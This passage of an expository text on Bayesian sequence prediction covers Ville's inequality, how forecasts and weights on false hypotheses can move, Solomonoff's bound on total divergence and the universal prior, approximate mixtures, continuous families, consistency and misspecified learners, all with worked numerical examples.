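The result goes back to Jean Ville (1939). *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a short proof. It uses the set of histories at which the weight first falls to δ times its starting value or lower. The weight after a history is its starting value times μ(history)/ξ(history), so each history in the set has μ(history) ≤ δ ξ(history). No history in the set is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under ξ add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under μ therefore add up to at most δ.

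The chance that the belief divergence ever rises k bits or more above its starting value is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A learner that starts with a weight of one half on the truth has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 0.05, and at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 0.005. This holds for runs of any length, whether or not the observations are independent. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) gives a related bound that is weaker because it covers only a fixed number of observations, not every moment along the way.

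The bound can be close to the actual chance. If the coin is fair and the alternative is a two-headed coin, the weight on the truth falls to 1/1025 only if the first ten flips all land heads. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, and the bound is about 1 in 512.

The update can also be interpreted as a bet. Suppose a bookmaker who knows the truth offers fair odds, and a gambler divides his money according to ξ. Each round multiplies his wealth by ξ(x)/μ(x), the same factor that multiplies the inverse of the learner's weight on the truth. Because the odds are fair, his chance of ever multiplying his money by ten is at most 10%. The learner's chance of ever losing nine-tenths of its weight on the truth is therefore also at most 10%.

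### Forecasts can get worse on average

The identity applies to belief divergence, and there is no similar guarantee for the step divergence. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner considers three possible probabilities of heads, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The learner's forecast for heads is 0.5, which is right, so its step divergence is zero.

If the first flip lands heads, the weights become 0.09, 0.10 and 0.81, and the forecast for the next flip rises to 0.788. The step divergence is now 0.291 bits. If the flip lands tails, the forecast falls by the same amount and the divergence is again 0.291 bits. So the first flip is certain to make the forecast worse, even though the learner updates correctly and its hypothesis set includes the truth.

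The first forecast is right only because two large errors cancel out. The learner is 90% sure that the coin is heavily biased but doesn't know in which direction. The flip gives it evidence about the direction, and the information gain is 0.478 bits. The weight on the truth still stays at 0.10 whichever way the coin lands, as the identity requires when the step divergence is zero.

Poland discusses a similar example with coins of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. He argues that the learner makes progress on the first flip and that belief divergence doesn't reflect it. He suggests using the entropy of the learner's weights instead, which measures how unsure the learner is about which hypothesis is true. In the example with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this entropy falls from 1.369 bits to 0.891, but mainly because the learner has moved its weight onto a false hypothesis. The benefit of the first flip comes with the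 second, which is now informative about the truth. If the second flip matches the first, the weight on the truth drops to 0.063, and if it doesn't, the weight rises to 0.236. The belief divergence falls by an average of 0.291 bits, which is the step divergence that the first flip created.

The forecasts don't then improve steadily. Over the first four flips, the expected step divergences are 0, 0.291, 0.276 and 0.309 bits.

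Entropy can also rise while a learner is approaching the truth. Poland gives a case in which the learner strongly favours a false hypothesis that the next observation refutes. Suppose the false hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and ten others, including the true one, have 0.01 each. If the false hypothesis rules out the next observation and the other ten all predict it with certainty, each of the ten ends up with a weight of 0.1. The entropy rises from 0.80 bits to 3.32, while the belief divergence falls from 6.64 bits to 3.32.

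Information gain doesn't track progress either, because it detects a change of belief without indicating whether the old or the new beliefs are more informative (*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, 2011).

### False hypotheses can gain weight

With only two hypotheses, the false one must lose weight on average, since the true one gains it. With three or more, a false hypothesis can gain weight too. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, work out exactly when this happens for coins. Suppose the true probability of heads is b, and a false hypothesis puts it at a. If the learner's forecast is y, the expected new weight of the false hypothesis is its old weight multiplied by

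ab/y + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − y)

This factor is 1 if y equals a or b, less than 1 if y lies between them, and more than 1 otherwise. So the false hypothesis loses weight on average only when the forecast lies between it and the truth. If the false hypothesis and the truth are on the same side of the forecast, evidence that raises the weight of the true hypothesis tends to raise the false one's too. In the three-coin example, the forecast equals the truth, so every hypothesis keeps its weight on average. For instance, the weight of the 0.1 hypothesis becomes either 0.09 or 0.81, which average 0.45.

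The expected weight on a false hypothesis can change direction during a run. In one of Hart and Rinott's examples, the true probability of heads is 0.65, but the learner gives this value only one part in 5,001 of its prior weight. It gives 82% to a fair coin and 18% to a coin with probability 0.85. The expected weight on the fair coin falls over the first 11 flips, because the results make 0.85 look more plausible. It then rises for about 70 flips, as evidence against 0.85 accumulates and the fair coin is the only other hypothesis with much weight. After that, it falls towards zero.

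The expected belief in a false value can rise for a long time before it falls for good. In one example, the true average is 1/3, the observations have a standard deviation of 100, and the learner's prior is a bell curve centred on zero. The learner's expected belief in an average of −1/3 falls for nearly 2,000 observations, then rises for about 30,000 more before it starts to fall for good. Some common set-ups don't allow repeated reversals. For coin flips with a uniform prior over all biases, the expected belief in any false value can rise at first, but once it starts to fall it never rises again.

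### What the learner itself expects

Someone who knows the truth expects the learner's weight on it to rise. The learner expects no change in the weight of any hypothesis, because it averages over its own forecast instead of the true probabilities:

Σ ξ(x) × w(ν) ν(x)/ξ(x) = w(ν) Σ ν(x) = w(ν)

The learner puts the chance of heads at 0.65, so it expects its weight on the 0.8 hypothesis after the flip to be 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5, the same as before the flip. If it expected the flip to raise that weight on average, it should have raised the weight already.

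The learner can still expect to become almost certain, without knowing which hypothesis it will settle on. QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning*, an online economics lecture, simulates a learner with two hypotheses, drawing each observation from the learner's own forecast. With a prior weight of 0.3 on the first hypothesis, the weight ended near 1 in 29.9% of 10,000 runs of 500 observations, and near 0 in the rest.

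*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) compares the two points of view in more detail. The informed observer's probability that the weight on the truth will move to a given value is the learner's probability of that move, multiplied by the ratio of the new weight to the old one. Our learner starts with a weight of 0.5 on the truth and gives a 65% chance that it will rise to 0.615. The informed observer's probability is 65% multiplied by 0.615/0.5, or about 80%. The paper applies this to a market in which an asset's price rises with the probability that traders give to good news. A trader who already knows that the news is good expects the next public report to raise the price on average, so he buys now. The uninformed traders expect no change in the probability on average.

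Their result can also hold for a group of hypotheses, but only if all the observer knows is that the truth lies in the group. Suppose the possible probabilities of heads are 3/8, 1/2 and 3/4, with equal weights, and the learner wants to know whether the coin is one of the last two. Its weight on the pair starts at 0.667. If the coin is in fact fair, a flip lowers that weight to 0.657 on average, even though the fair coin belongs to the pair. The learner initially gives heads a probability of 0.542, so a fair coin produces more tails than it expects, and tails favour the 3/8 hypothesis. A trader who knew that the coin was fair would therefore sell an asset whose price followed this weight, whereas one who knew only that the truth was in the pair would buy it.

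The contrast is sharper for belief divergence. Averaged over the learner's own forecast, minus the log of its weight on the 0.8 hypothesis rises from 1 bit to 1.088. The rise of 0.088 bits is D(ξ‖μ), the relative entropy in the reverse order. The learner gives the 0.8 hypothesis only an even chance of being true, so this rise doesn't mean it expects to be misled. When belief divergence is measured by the weight on whichever hypothesis is true, the learner expects it to fall by 0.078 bits if the probability of heads is 0.8 and by 0.068 if the coin is fair. The average, weighted by its beliefs, is 0.073 bits.

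This average is also the information gain the learner expects from the flip, called the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) stresses that mutual information is a property of the whole experiment, including the prior, and not of any one set of updated beliefs. Lattimore and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on which environment is true, so the learner can calculate it.

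### Averaged over the prior, forecasts never get worse

Although forecasts can get worse on average when one particular hypothesis is true, they can't get worse when averaged over all the hypotheses using the learner's prior weights, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis. Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove this for log loss and other loss functions in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*. Intuitively, a learner can always ignore an extra observation, so having it can't raise the lowest average loss the learner can achieve.

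For log loss, the proof takes three steps. Let ξₙ be the forecast after n observations, ξₙ₊₁ the forecast after one more, and X an observation that comes after the first n + 1.

1. The environment's entropy adds the same amount to both forecasts' average log loss on X, so any difference in average log loss is a difference in average step divergence. Because the observations are independent and identically distributed, it doesn't matter that ξₙ skips an observation before forecasting X.
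2. The difference between the two average log losses is the average of log( ξₙ₊₁(X) / ξₙ(X) ).
3. When one averages over the prior, the probabilities for X given the first n + 1 observations are exactly ξₙ₊₁. So the average in step 2 is the expected value of D(ξₙ₊₁‖ξₙ), which can't be negative.

The average step divergence after n + 1 observations is therefore no higher than after n. The three-coin example, in which one flip made the forecast worse for a fair coin, is consistent with this.

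| True probability of heads | Prior weight | Step divergence before the first flip, bits | Expected step divergence after it, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.531 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.291 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.531 | 0.216 |
| Average over the prior | | 0.478 | 0.223 |

The flip lowers the divergence a lot if the coin is biased, which the learner considers 90% likely, and raises it if the coin is fair. The average divergence falls because the fair coin gets little weight in the average. If the coin really is fair, the divergence still rises, so the guarantee about the average is relevant only to the extent that the prior is reasonable.

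The condition on the observations also matters. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under both, the first flip is fair, but the second is certain to land heads under one and tails under the other. The learner's forecast for the first flip matches the true probabilities under either hypothesis, and the learner learns nothing from the result. It then forecasts a 50% chance of heads on the second flip, so the step divergence rises from zero to 1 bit under both hypotheses, and hence on average over the prior.

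## How the prior limits total divergence, and how fast it falls

If a Bayesian learner's hypothesis set contains the truth, the learner's total divergence is at most log(1/w) over a run of any length, where w is the prior weight it gave to the true hypothesis. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, the limit is 9.97 bits.

### The limit

The learner's mixture gives a sequence the probability Σ w(ν) ν(x₁…xₙ). No term of this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true hypothesis μ:

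ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(μ) μ(x₁…xₙ)

The ratio μ/ξ is therefore at most 1/w(μ) for every sequence the environment can produce. Taking logarithms and averaging over those sequences gives

D(μ‖ξ) over n observations ≤ log( 1/w(μ) )

By the chain rule, the left side is the total divergence. Hutter uses this proof, which allows the observations to depend on each other in any way. Poland credits the result to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978. Poland's own proof uses the one-step identity: belief divergence starts at log(1/w), so its average falls can't add up to more than that.

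Poland's proof also shows that the total divergence reaches its limit only if the learner ends up certain of the truth, because the total after n observations is log(1/w) minus the expected belief divergence that remains. A learner with equal weights on 0.8 and 0.5 as the probability of heads has a limit of 1 bit, and so does one with equal weights on 0.8 and 0.79. If the true value is 0.8, both totals approach 1 bit, but the second learner needs many thousands of flips to get close because its forecasts are nearly right from the start.

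The limit depends only mildly on the prior. For a million equally weighted hypotheses it is 19.9 bits, only twice the 9.97 bits for a thousand. By comparison, a learner that never updates and always gives heads a probability of 0.65 passes 9.97 bits after 128 flips. Poland compares the limit to the number of bits a teacher would need to name the true hypothesis. In a suitable code, naming a hypothesis of weight w takes about log₂(1/w) bits, and a learner that finds the truth without a teacher loses no more than that.

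### Single runs

The limit applies to an average over runs, and an unlucky run can exceed it. The earlier learner, which gives equal weight to a fair coin and a two-headed one, has a limit of 1 bit. If the coin is fair but the first ten flips all land heads, the step divergences over the first eleven flips add up to 23.6 bits.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the step divergences in a single run add up to no more than

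e × ln(6/δ) × ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w) ) nats

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, the bound is about 212 nats, while the expected total is at most 6.9. The bound grows with the square of ln(1/δ), and Lattimore and colleagues use the fair and two-headed coins to show that this growth is unavoidable. Each further head increases the next step's divergence by about half a bit, so the sum grows with the square of the streak's length. Squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2 at any step, and the bound on its total grows only linearly with ln(1/δ). That bound is ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ), which is 16.1 in the same example.

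### How often a forecast can be wrong

A limited total leaves room for only so many large errors. In nats, the squared distance between forecast and truth is never more than the step divergence, so the expected squared distances also add up to at most ln(1/w). Every time the forecast for some outcome is off by more than ε, it uses up more than ε² of this total. Hutter concludes that the expected number of such times is at most

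ln(1/w) / ε²

For 1,000 hypotheses and an error of 0.1, that is 691 times in an endless run. With only two outcomes, an error in one comes with an equal error in the other, which halves the number to 345.

The bound doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Two hypotheses can agree about the first million observations and disagree about the next, so the first million give the learner no evidence for choosing between them. This can't happen if the observations are independent and identically distributed under every hypothesis. In that case, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* states that the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n is at most a constant times ln(1/w)/n.

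A forecast error that is small in absolute terms can still be large relative to the true probability. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses about a rare event, whose probability at step t is 1/(2t³) under the true hypothesis and 1/(2t²) under the false one. There is a positive chance that the event never happens, in which case the learner keeps substantial weight on both hypotheses forever. With equal prior weights, its forecast for the event at step 1,000 is then more than 400 times too high, and the factor keeps growing. The difference between the forecast and the true probability still goes to zero. Hutter also proves that, with probability one, the ratio between them goes to 1 for the outcomes that actually occur.

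### Extra loss from decisions

Suppose the learner has to choose an action before each observation. The action doesn't affect the observation, and its loss, between 0 and 1, depends on what the observation turns out to be. The learner picks the action y with the lowest expected loss under its forecast ξ, while someone who knew the truth would pick y*. The learner's extra expected loss is

Σ μ(x) [ loss(x, y) − loss(x, y*) ]

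If ξ replaced μ in this sum, the result would be zero or less, because the learner preferred y. The extra loss is therefore at most Σ (μ(x) − ξ(x)) [ loss(x, y) − loss(x, y*) ], which can't exceed the absolute distance Σ |μ(x) − ξ(x)|. That distance is at most √(2d), where d is the step divergence in nats. Because the square root is concave, the total extra loss over n steps is at most √(2nD), where D is the total divergence. Neri Merhav and Meir Feder published this bound in 1998.

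Hutter's own bound takes into account how hard the problem is. If L is the total expected loss of someone who knows the truth, the learner's extra loss is at most

D + √(4LD + D²)

The table applies both bounds to 10,000 decisions by a learner with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses.

| Total loss of someone who knows the truth | Limit on extra loss, Hutter | Limit on extra loss, Merhav and Feder |
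|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 372 |
| 100 | 59.9 | 372 |
| 5,000 | 379 | 372 |

Hutter's bound is much lower when an informed decision maker would rarely make mistakes. If that decision maker's total loss stays finite for ever, so does the learner's.

When the environment is fully predictable and the learner only has to guess the next symbol, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Whenever the learner guesses wrong, it has given the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that symbol is at least 1 bit. Its total log loss is at most 9.97 bits, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

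The argument for √(2nD) works for any belief, not only for a mixture ξ that contains the truth. It shows that the average extra loss per decision, at most √(2D/n), goes to zero whenever the total divergence grows more slowly than n. Two economics papers develop this idea. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, consider an observer with any belief about a process. They bound the average distance between the observer's forecasts and the true probabilities by a function of the relative entropy over the first n observations, and use the bound to measure how much the observer loses while learning in repeated decisions. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Relative Entropy in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an agent whose payoff can depend on earlier outcomes as well as the latest one, such as a trader who watches daily prices. They give conditions on relative entropy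 under which the agent eventually learns to act optimally, and show that low relative entropy is enough.

### A prior for every computable environment

The limit is useful only if the hypothesis set contains the true environment, so Solomonoff proposed a set that contains every environment a computer could simulate. He weighted these environments by program length. The universal prior gives an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The weights sum to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another.

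The limit on total divergence is then K(μ) bits. If a 500-bit program prints the digits of π in binary, the universal predictor makes at most 500 wrong guesses, however many digits it sees. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* argues that no other reasonable prior does essentially better. Any prior that a short program can compute gives μ a weight of at most a constant times 2^(−K(μ)).

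That constant is a weakness, because it depends on the choice of machine. Switching machines changes K by a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a long record but can make forecasts from a short one almost arbitrary. The limit can also be far larger than the loss still to come. If every observation is the same photograph, which takes a million bits to describe, the limit is about a million bits, but almost all of the loss comes with the first observation. Hutter and Alexey Chernov proved a bound on the remaining loss that depends on how long a program for the environment must be if it is given the record so far. In the photograph example, that program is very short.

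After n ones in a row, the predictor assigns a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when a short program can print n. If each one records a sunrise, the predictor oddly assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on most days near it.

No computer can run this predictor. Finding K(μ) would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. No other method of computing the predictor's forecasts would work either. Suppose a program could compute them. Another program could then generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability below 60%, since at least one of the two bits always qualifies. The sequence would be computable, so the predictor's total loss on it should be finite, but this contradicts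 the fact that it loses more than 0.73 bits at every step. For any computable predictor, the same construction produces a computable sequence on which its total loss is infinite. In practice, people use approximations, such as file compressors and methods that limit the running time of programs.

### Learners that use one hypothesis at a time

Averaging over all hypotheses can take a lot of computation, and many practical methods act on a single one. Poland compares the mixture with using the hypothesis that has the highest current weight, and with drawing a hypothesis at random at each step, with probability equal to its weight.

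His proofs use a potential, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected fall at each step is at least the expected error at that step. The expected errors therefore can't add up to more than the potential's starting value. Belief divergence is a potential for the mixture, but not for a learner that draws hypotheses at random. Suppose a coin is fair and the learner gives 99% of its weight to that hypothesis. It spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible sequences of m flips, treating each as a separate hypothesis that predicts every flip with certainty. The mixture's forecast is always 0.5, and the belief divergence stays at 0.0145 bits. But at each of the m flips, there is a 1% chance that the learner draws one of the false hypotheses and forecasts the result with certainty. The total expected error grows with m, which can be arbitrarily large.

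The entropy H of the weights grows with m. Poland shows that, when averaged over the learner's own forecast ξ, the expected fall in H is at least the expected squared Hellinger distance between the randomly drawn forecast and the mixture's. The observations come from the environment μ, but dividing H by the current weight w on the truth corrects for this. Bayes' rule multiplies 1/w by ξ(x)/μ(x), which turns an average over μ into an average over ξ. H/w is therefore a valid potential, and it starts at 6,908 for 1,000 equal hypotheses.

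A more elaborate potential brings the starting value down to

(1 + ln N) × ( ln(1 + H) + ln(1/w) )

for N hypotheses, or about 71 in the example. This covers the distance from the mixture. Adding the mixture's own distance from the truth, by the triangle inequality, gives the figure in the table.

| How the learner forecasts | Limit on total squared Hellinger distance from the truth, 1,000 equal hypotheses |
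|---|---|
| Averages over all hypotheses | 6.9 |
| Draws a hypothesis at random | about 122 |
| Uses the most probable hypothesis | 21,000 |

The last limit is 21/w. Poland notes that the error is of order 1/w in some constructed cases but far smaller in many important ones.

### Approximate mixtures

A learner may also compute the mixture imperfectly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine this because training a language model to minimise log loss on text from many sources moves it towards a Bayes mixture over those sources but never all the way. They assume that the predictor ρ satisfies D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η bits over the whole run, where ξ is the mixture, and ask how far ρ can be from a particular environment.

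On average over the prior, the answer is simple. Splitting log(ν/ρ) into log(ν/ξ) + log(ξ/ρ) and averaging gives

average of D(ν‖ρ) = average of D(ν‖ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

so the approximation adds at most η bits. In a single environment with prior weight w, it can add much more. Li and Teng prove that

D(μ‖ρ) ≤ 1.58 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

and that the term η/w can't be removed. An environment of weight w contributes only a fraction w of its extra error to the average, so a large error there barely shows.

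The proof that the term is unavoidable uses a rare prefix, an opening that is improbable under the mixture but certain in one environment. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, each a fixed sequence of zeros and ones that can be identified by its first ten digits. After those digits, the exact mixture predicts the rest with certainty. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except after one of these ten-digit prefixes, where it gives even odds on each of the next 100 digits. That prefix has probability 1 in 1,000 under the mixture, so the change adds only 0.1 bits of divergence on average. In the environment that starts with that prefix, it adds 100 bits, ten times the limit for the exact mixture. In general, if the prefix has probability q under the mixture, ρ can give even odds on about η/q digits while keeping its average divergence from the mixture within η bits.

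With the universal prior, the extra error can be of order η × 2^(K(μ)). If η is a millionth of a bit and the shortest program is 40 bits long, that is about a million bits. Li and Teng suggest that the contrast between average and worst case helps explain why language models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. A possible remedy is to add training data from a neglected family of tasks. If this data makes up a fraction λ of the total, the average extra error on that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before.

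Li and Teng's guarantees become harder to obtain when the predictor learns from a finite sample. If it gives probability zero to something that can happen but didn't appear in the sample, its relative entropy is infinite. Li and Teng show that squared error still gives useful bounds in this case.

### Continuous families

If a learner spreads its belief smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, log(1/w) is infinite and limits nothing. But the proof still works if one keeps a group of hypotheses from the sum instead of a single one. Suppose the observations are independent, and let N be a set of hypotheses to which the relative entropy from the truth is at most ε nats per observation. If w(N) is the total prior weight of the set, then

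total divergence ≤ ln( 1/w(N) ) + nε

The total divergence is at most a fixed amount, determined by the prior weight of the set, plus ε per observation because the hypotheses in the set are slightly wrong.

For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the biases between 0.484 and 0.516 have a total weight of 0.032, and each is within about 0.0005 nats of the truth. Over 1,000 tosses, the limit on total divergence is therefore 3.45 + 0.5 = 3.95 nats. Narrowing the band raises the first term, and widening it raises the second. The best width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the typical error in estimating a parameter from n observations. With d parameters, the weight of the best set therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), and the limit grows like (d/2) ln n.

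Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the constant in 1990. Under mild conditions on the family and the prior, and for large n,

total divergence ≈ (d/2) ln( n/(2πe) ) + ½ ln det J(θ) + ln( 1/w(θ) )

w(θ) is the prior density at the true parameter θ. J(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change with the parameters. For a coin it is the single number 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 if the coin is fair. With a uniform prior, w(θ) = 1, so 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 2.035 + 0.693, or about 2.73 nats.

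We can check this figure exactly. With a uniform prior, the learner forecasts by Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads after k heads in n tosses. Under both this rule and a fair coin, every order is equally likely given the number of heads, so the two distributions differ only in the probability they give each number of heads. Laplace's rule makes every number from 0 to n equally likely, so the total divergence is ln(n + 1) minus the entropy of the number of heads under the fair coin. For 1,000 tosses, this is 6.909 − 4.180 = 2.729 nats.

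| Tosses of a fair coin | Total divergence of Laplace's rule, nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.18 |

The total keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in the number of tosses, n, adds only about 1.15 nats. The expected step divergence falls roughly as 1/(2n), or as d/(2n) for a model with d parameters.

*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) extends the law to observations that depend on each other and whose distribution changes over time. It gives an upper bound with 2π in place of 2πe, which is half a nat higher per parameter and comes to 3.23 nats for the coin. The bound covers Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend on the present one. A chain with ten states has 90 free parameters, so its total divergence grows like 45 ln n.

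The prior affects only the constant, but the constant can matter in a short run. With a uniform prior, the total over 1,000 tosses is about 4.3 nats if the coin lands heads one time in a hundred, compared with 2.73 for a fair coin. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior density proportional to the square root of det J, which cancels the Fisher information in the formula. The total is then about 3.18 nats for every bias that isn't too close to 0 or 1.

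A learner can also give some special values a positive weight. If it puts half its prior on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest uniformly, its total divergence for a fair coin never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For any other bias, its total divergence is at most 0.69 nats more than that of Laplace's rule. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* applies this to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. With a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, the probability of that hypothesis stays at zero however many black ravens the learner sees. If the hypothesis starts with a weight of one half, 100 black ravens raise its probability to 99%, and the probability that the next raven isn't black falls from 1 in 102 to 1 in 10,404. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable proportion. Even if the true proportion is uncomputable, the universal predictor's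 total divergence exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant.

### The average cost of learning

For both countable and continuous sets of hypotheses, the average of the total divergence over the prior equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the first n observations. This extends the one-flip result to a whole run. The two are equal because mutual information is the average of log( ν(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) when one draws ν from the prior and the observations from ν, and for a fixed ν, the average over the observations is the total divergence. David Haussler and Manfred Opper used this identity to derive bounds on the total divergence from how far apart the hypotheses are.

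On average, then, a learner's extra log loss equals the information the observations carry about the hypothesis. For a coin with a uniform prior, 1,000 tosses carry about 3.0 nats (4.4 bits) of information about the bias, about as much as learning which of 21 equally likely ranges it falls in. For a countable set of hypotheses, this information can't exceed the entropy of the prior. So if that entropy is finite, the average total divergence is finite, even though the limit log(1/w) may be very large for some hypotheses.

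### Which priors lead to the truth

The inequality for neighbourhoods gives a general condition for learning. Dividing it by n shows that the average step divergence is at most ε + ln(1/w(N))/n, and the second term goes to zero as n grows. Suppose that for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive total weight to the hypotheses within relative entropy ε of the truth. Then the average step divergence goes to zero, and so does the average extra loss per decision, even if the truth itself has weight zero.

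Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*, calls Bayesian learning consistent if the weight the learner gives to every neighbourhood of the truth goes to 1, for some sufficiently demanding notion of a neighbourhood. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, the relative entropy condition ensures this for weak neighbourhoods. These contain the distributions that give nearly the same averages as the truth for a finite list of bounded, continuous quantities. Stricter notions, such as those based on Hellinger distance, also require a limit on how many irregular hypotheses the prior supports.

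Total divergence can keep growing even when the prior gives weight to hypotheses that are close to the truth in a weaker sense than relative entropy. Suppose each observation is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. For each k, the learner has a hypothesis that is nearly right about numbers up to k but multiplies the probability of every larger number by e^(−2ᵏ). As k grows, these hypotheses approach the truth in squared distance, but their relative entropy never falls below 0.69 nats because the numbers they nearly rule out still turn up. The learner also has a hypothesis that the coin lands heads three times in four, which is only 0.29 nats from the truth. If the prior weights fall fast enough with k, the learner becomes certain of this biased coin, and its total divergence then grows by 0.29 nats per observation. In 1963, David Freedman constructed a prior with the same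 outcome.

In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed that this can happen with priors that statisticians might actually use. In their example, a learner measures a fixed quantity with errors whose distribution is unknown except that it is symmetric around zero. The prior for the errors is based on the Dirichlet process, a standard choice for unknown distributions. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the learner becomes nearly certain of a value that is too high, then of one too low by the same amount, and keeps switching between them as the data accumulate. The Dirichlet process puts all its weight on distributions concentrated on separate points. The relative entropy from a smooth distribution to any of these is infinite, so the prior gives no weight to any relative entropy neighbourhood of the truth.

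These examples are consistent with a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It shows that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian learner gives probability one to its own beliefs converging on the truth. The theorem allows exceptions in a set of environments to which the prior gives probability zero, and that set can be large by other standards. The true error distribution in Diaconis and Freedman's example belongs to this set. The learner is certain in advance that it will find the right value, and nothing in its own calculations would indicate otherwise.

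## When none of the learner's hypotheses is true

A learner is misspecified if its hypothesis set does not contain the true distribution. With independent observations, a misspecified Bayesian learner usually becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Its forecasts then stay about that far from the truth however much data it sees, and they may have been closer at the start.

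### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.7. Their relative entropies from the truth are 0.029 and 0.126 bits. Each observation x multiplies the odds between two hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂ by ν₁(x)/ν₂(x), so on average it changes the log odds by

Σ μ(x) log( ν₁(x)/ν₂(x) ) = D(μ‖ν₂) − D(μ‖ν₁)

By the law of large numbers, the log odds in favour of the hypothesis closer to the truth therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations. In the example, they grow by an average of 0.096 bits per toss. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the odds for 0.4 over 0.7 rise by a factor of about 800. Chance still matters a lot after 100 tosses, since the factor is only 1.5 with 55 heads but more than 400,000 with 45. If the learner starts with equal weights, the 0.7 hypothesis is ahead after 100 tosses in about 14% of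 runs, and after 1,000 tosses in about 0.04%.

As the weight moves to 0.4, the step divergence approaches 0.029 bits. But the learner's first forecast was 0.55, which is only 0.007 bits from the truth, so learning has made its forecasts worse. The one-step identity allows this once the truth is missing from the set. For any hypothesis ν, the expected fall in −log w(ν) is

D(μ‖ξ) − D(μ‖ν)

If ν is true, the second term is zero and the fall can't be negative. Here the first forecast is closer to the truth than either hypothesis, so the first toss lowers the log of both weights on average, by 0.119 bits for the hypothesis 0.7 and by 0.022 bits for the other.

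The limit on total divergence still holds in a weaker form. For independent observations and any hypothesis ν, the same proof gives

total divergence over n observations ≤ log( 1/w(ν) ) + n D(μ‖ν)

In the example, this is 1 bit plus 0.029 bits per toss. So a misspecified learner does, on average, at most slightly worse over a run than its best hypothesis.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the weight ends up within a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the least relative entropy from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger hypothesis sets, with conditions on the size of the set and on how much prior weight lies near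 the best hypotheses.

### Concentration on every record

These results hold with high probability or with probability one, but a related result holds for every possible record. Suppose the learner treats its observations as independent, and let f be the frequencies of the outcomes in a record of length n. The weight of a hypothesis is then exactly proportional to

w(ν) × 2^( −n D(f‖ν) )

with D in bits. The learner therefore favours hypotheses close to the observed frequencies, whatever process produced them. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the divergences from the record are 0.066 bits for 0.4 and 0.072 for 0.7, and the difference of 0.006 bits over 100 tosses gives the factor of 1.5.

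With finitely many hypotheses, the formula shows directly how fast the worse ones lose weight. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, prove a similar result for infinite sets. Take the hypotheses whose relative entropy from the record is within ε nats of the lowest available. The odds for this group against all the others are at least

A × e^(αεn)

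for any α below 1, where A depends on the prior, α and ε but not on the record. The proof requires a finite number of possible outcomes. It also requires a prior that gives every neighbourhood of a given size, around any hypothesis in its support, at least some fixed weight. A bell-curve prior over every possible average fails this second condition, because a record can point to a value so far out in the tail that no fixed number of observations is sure to outweigh the prior.

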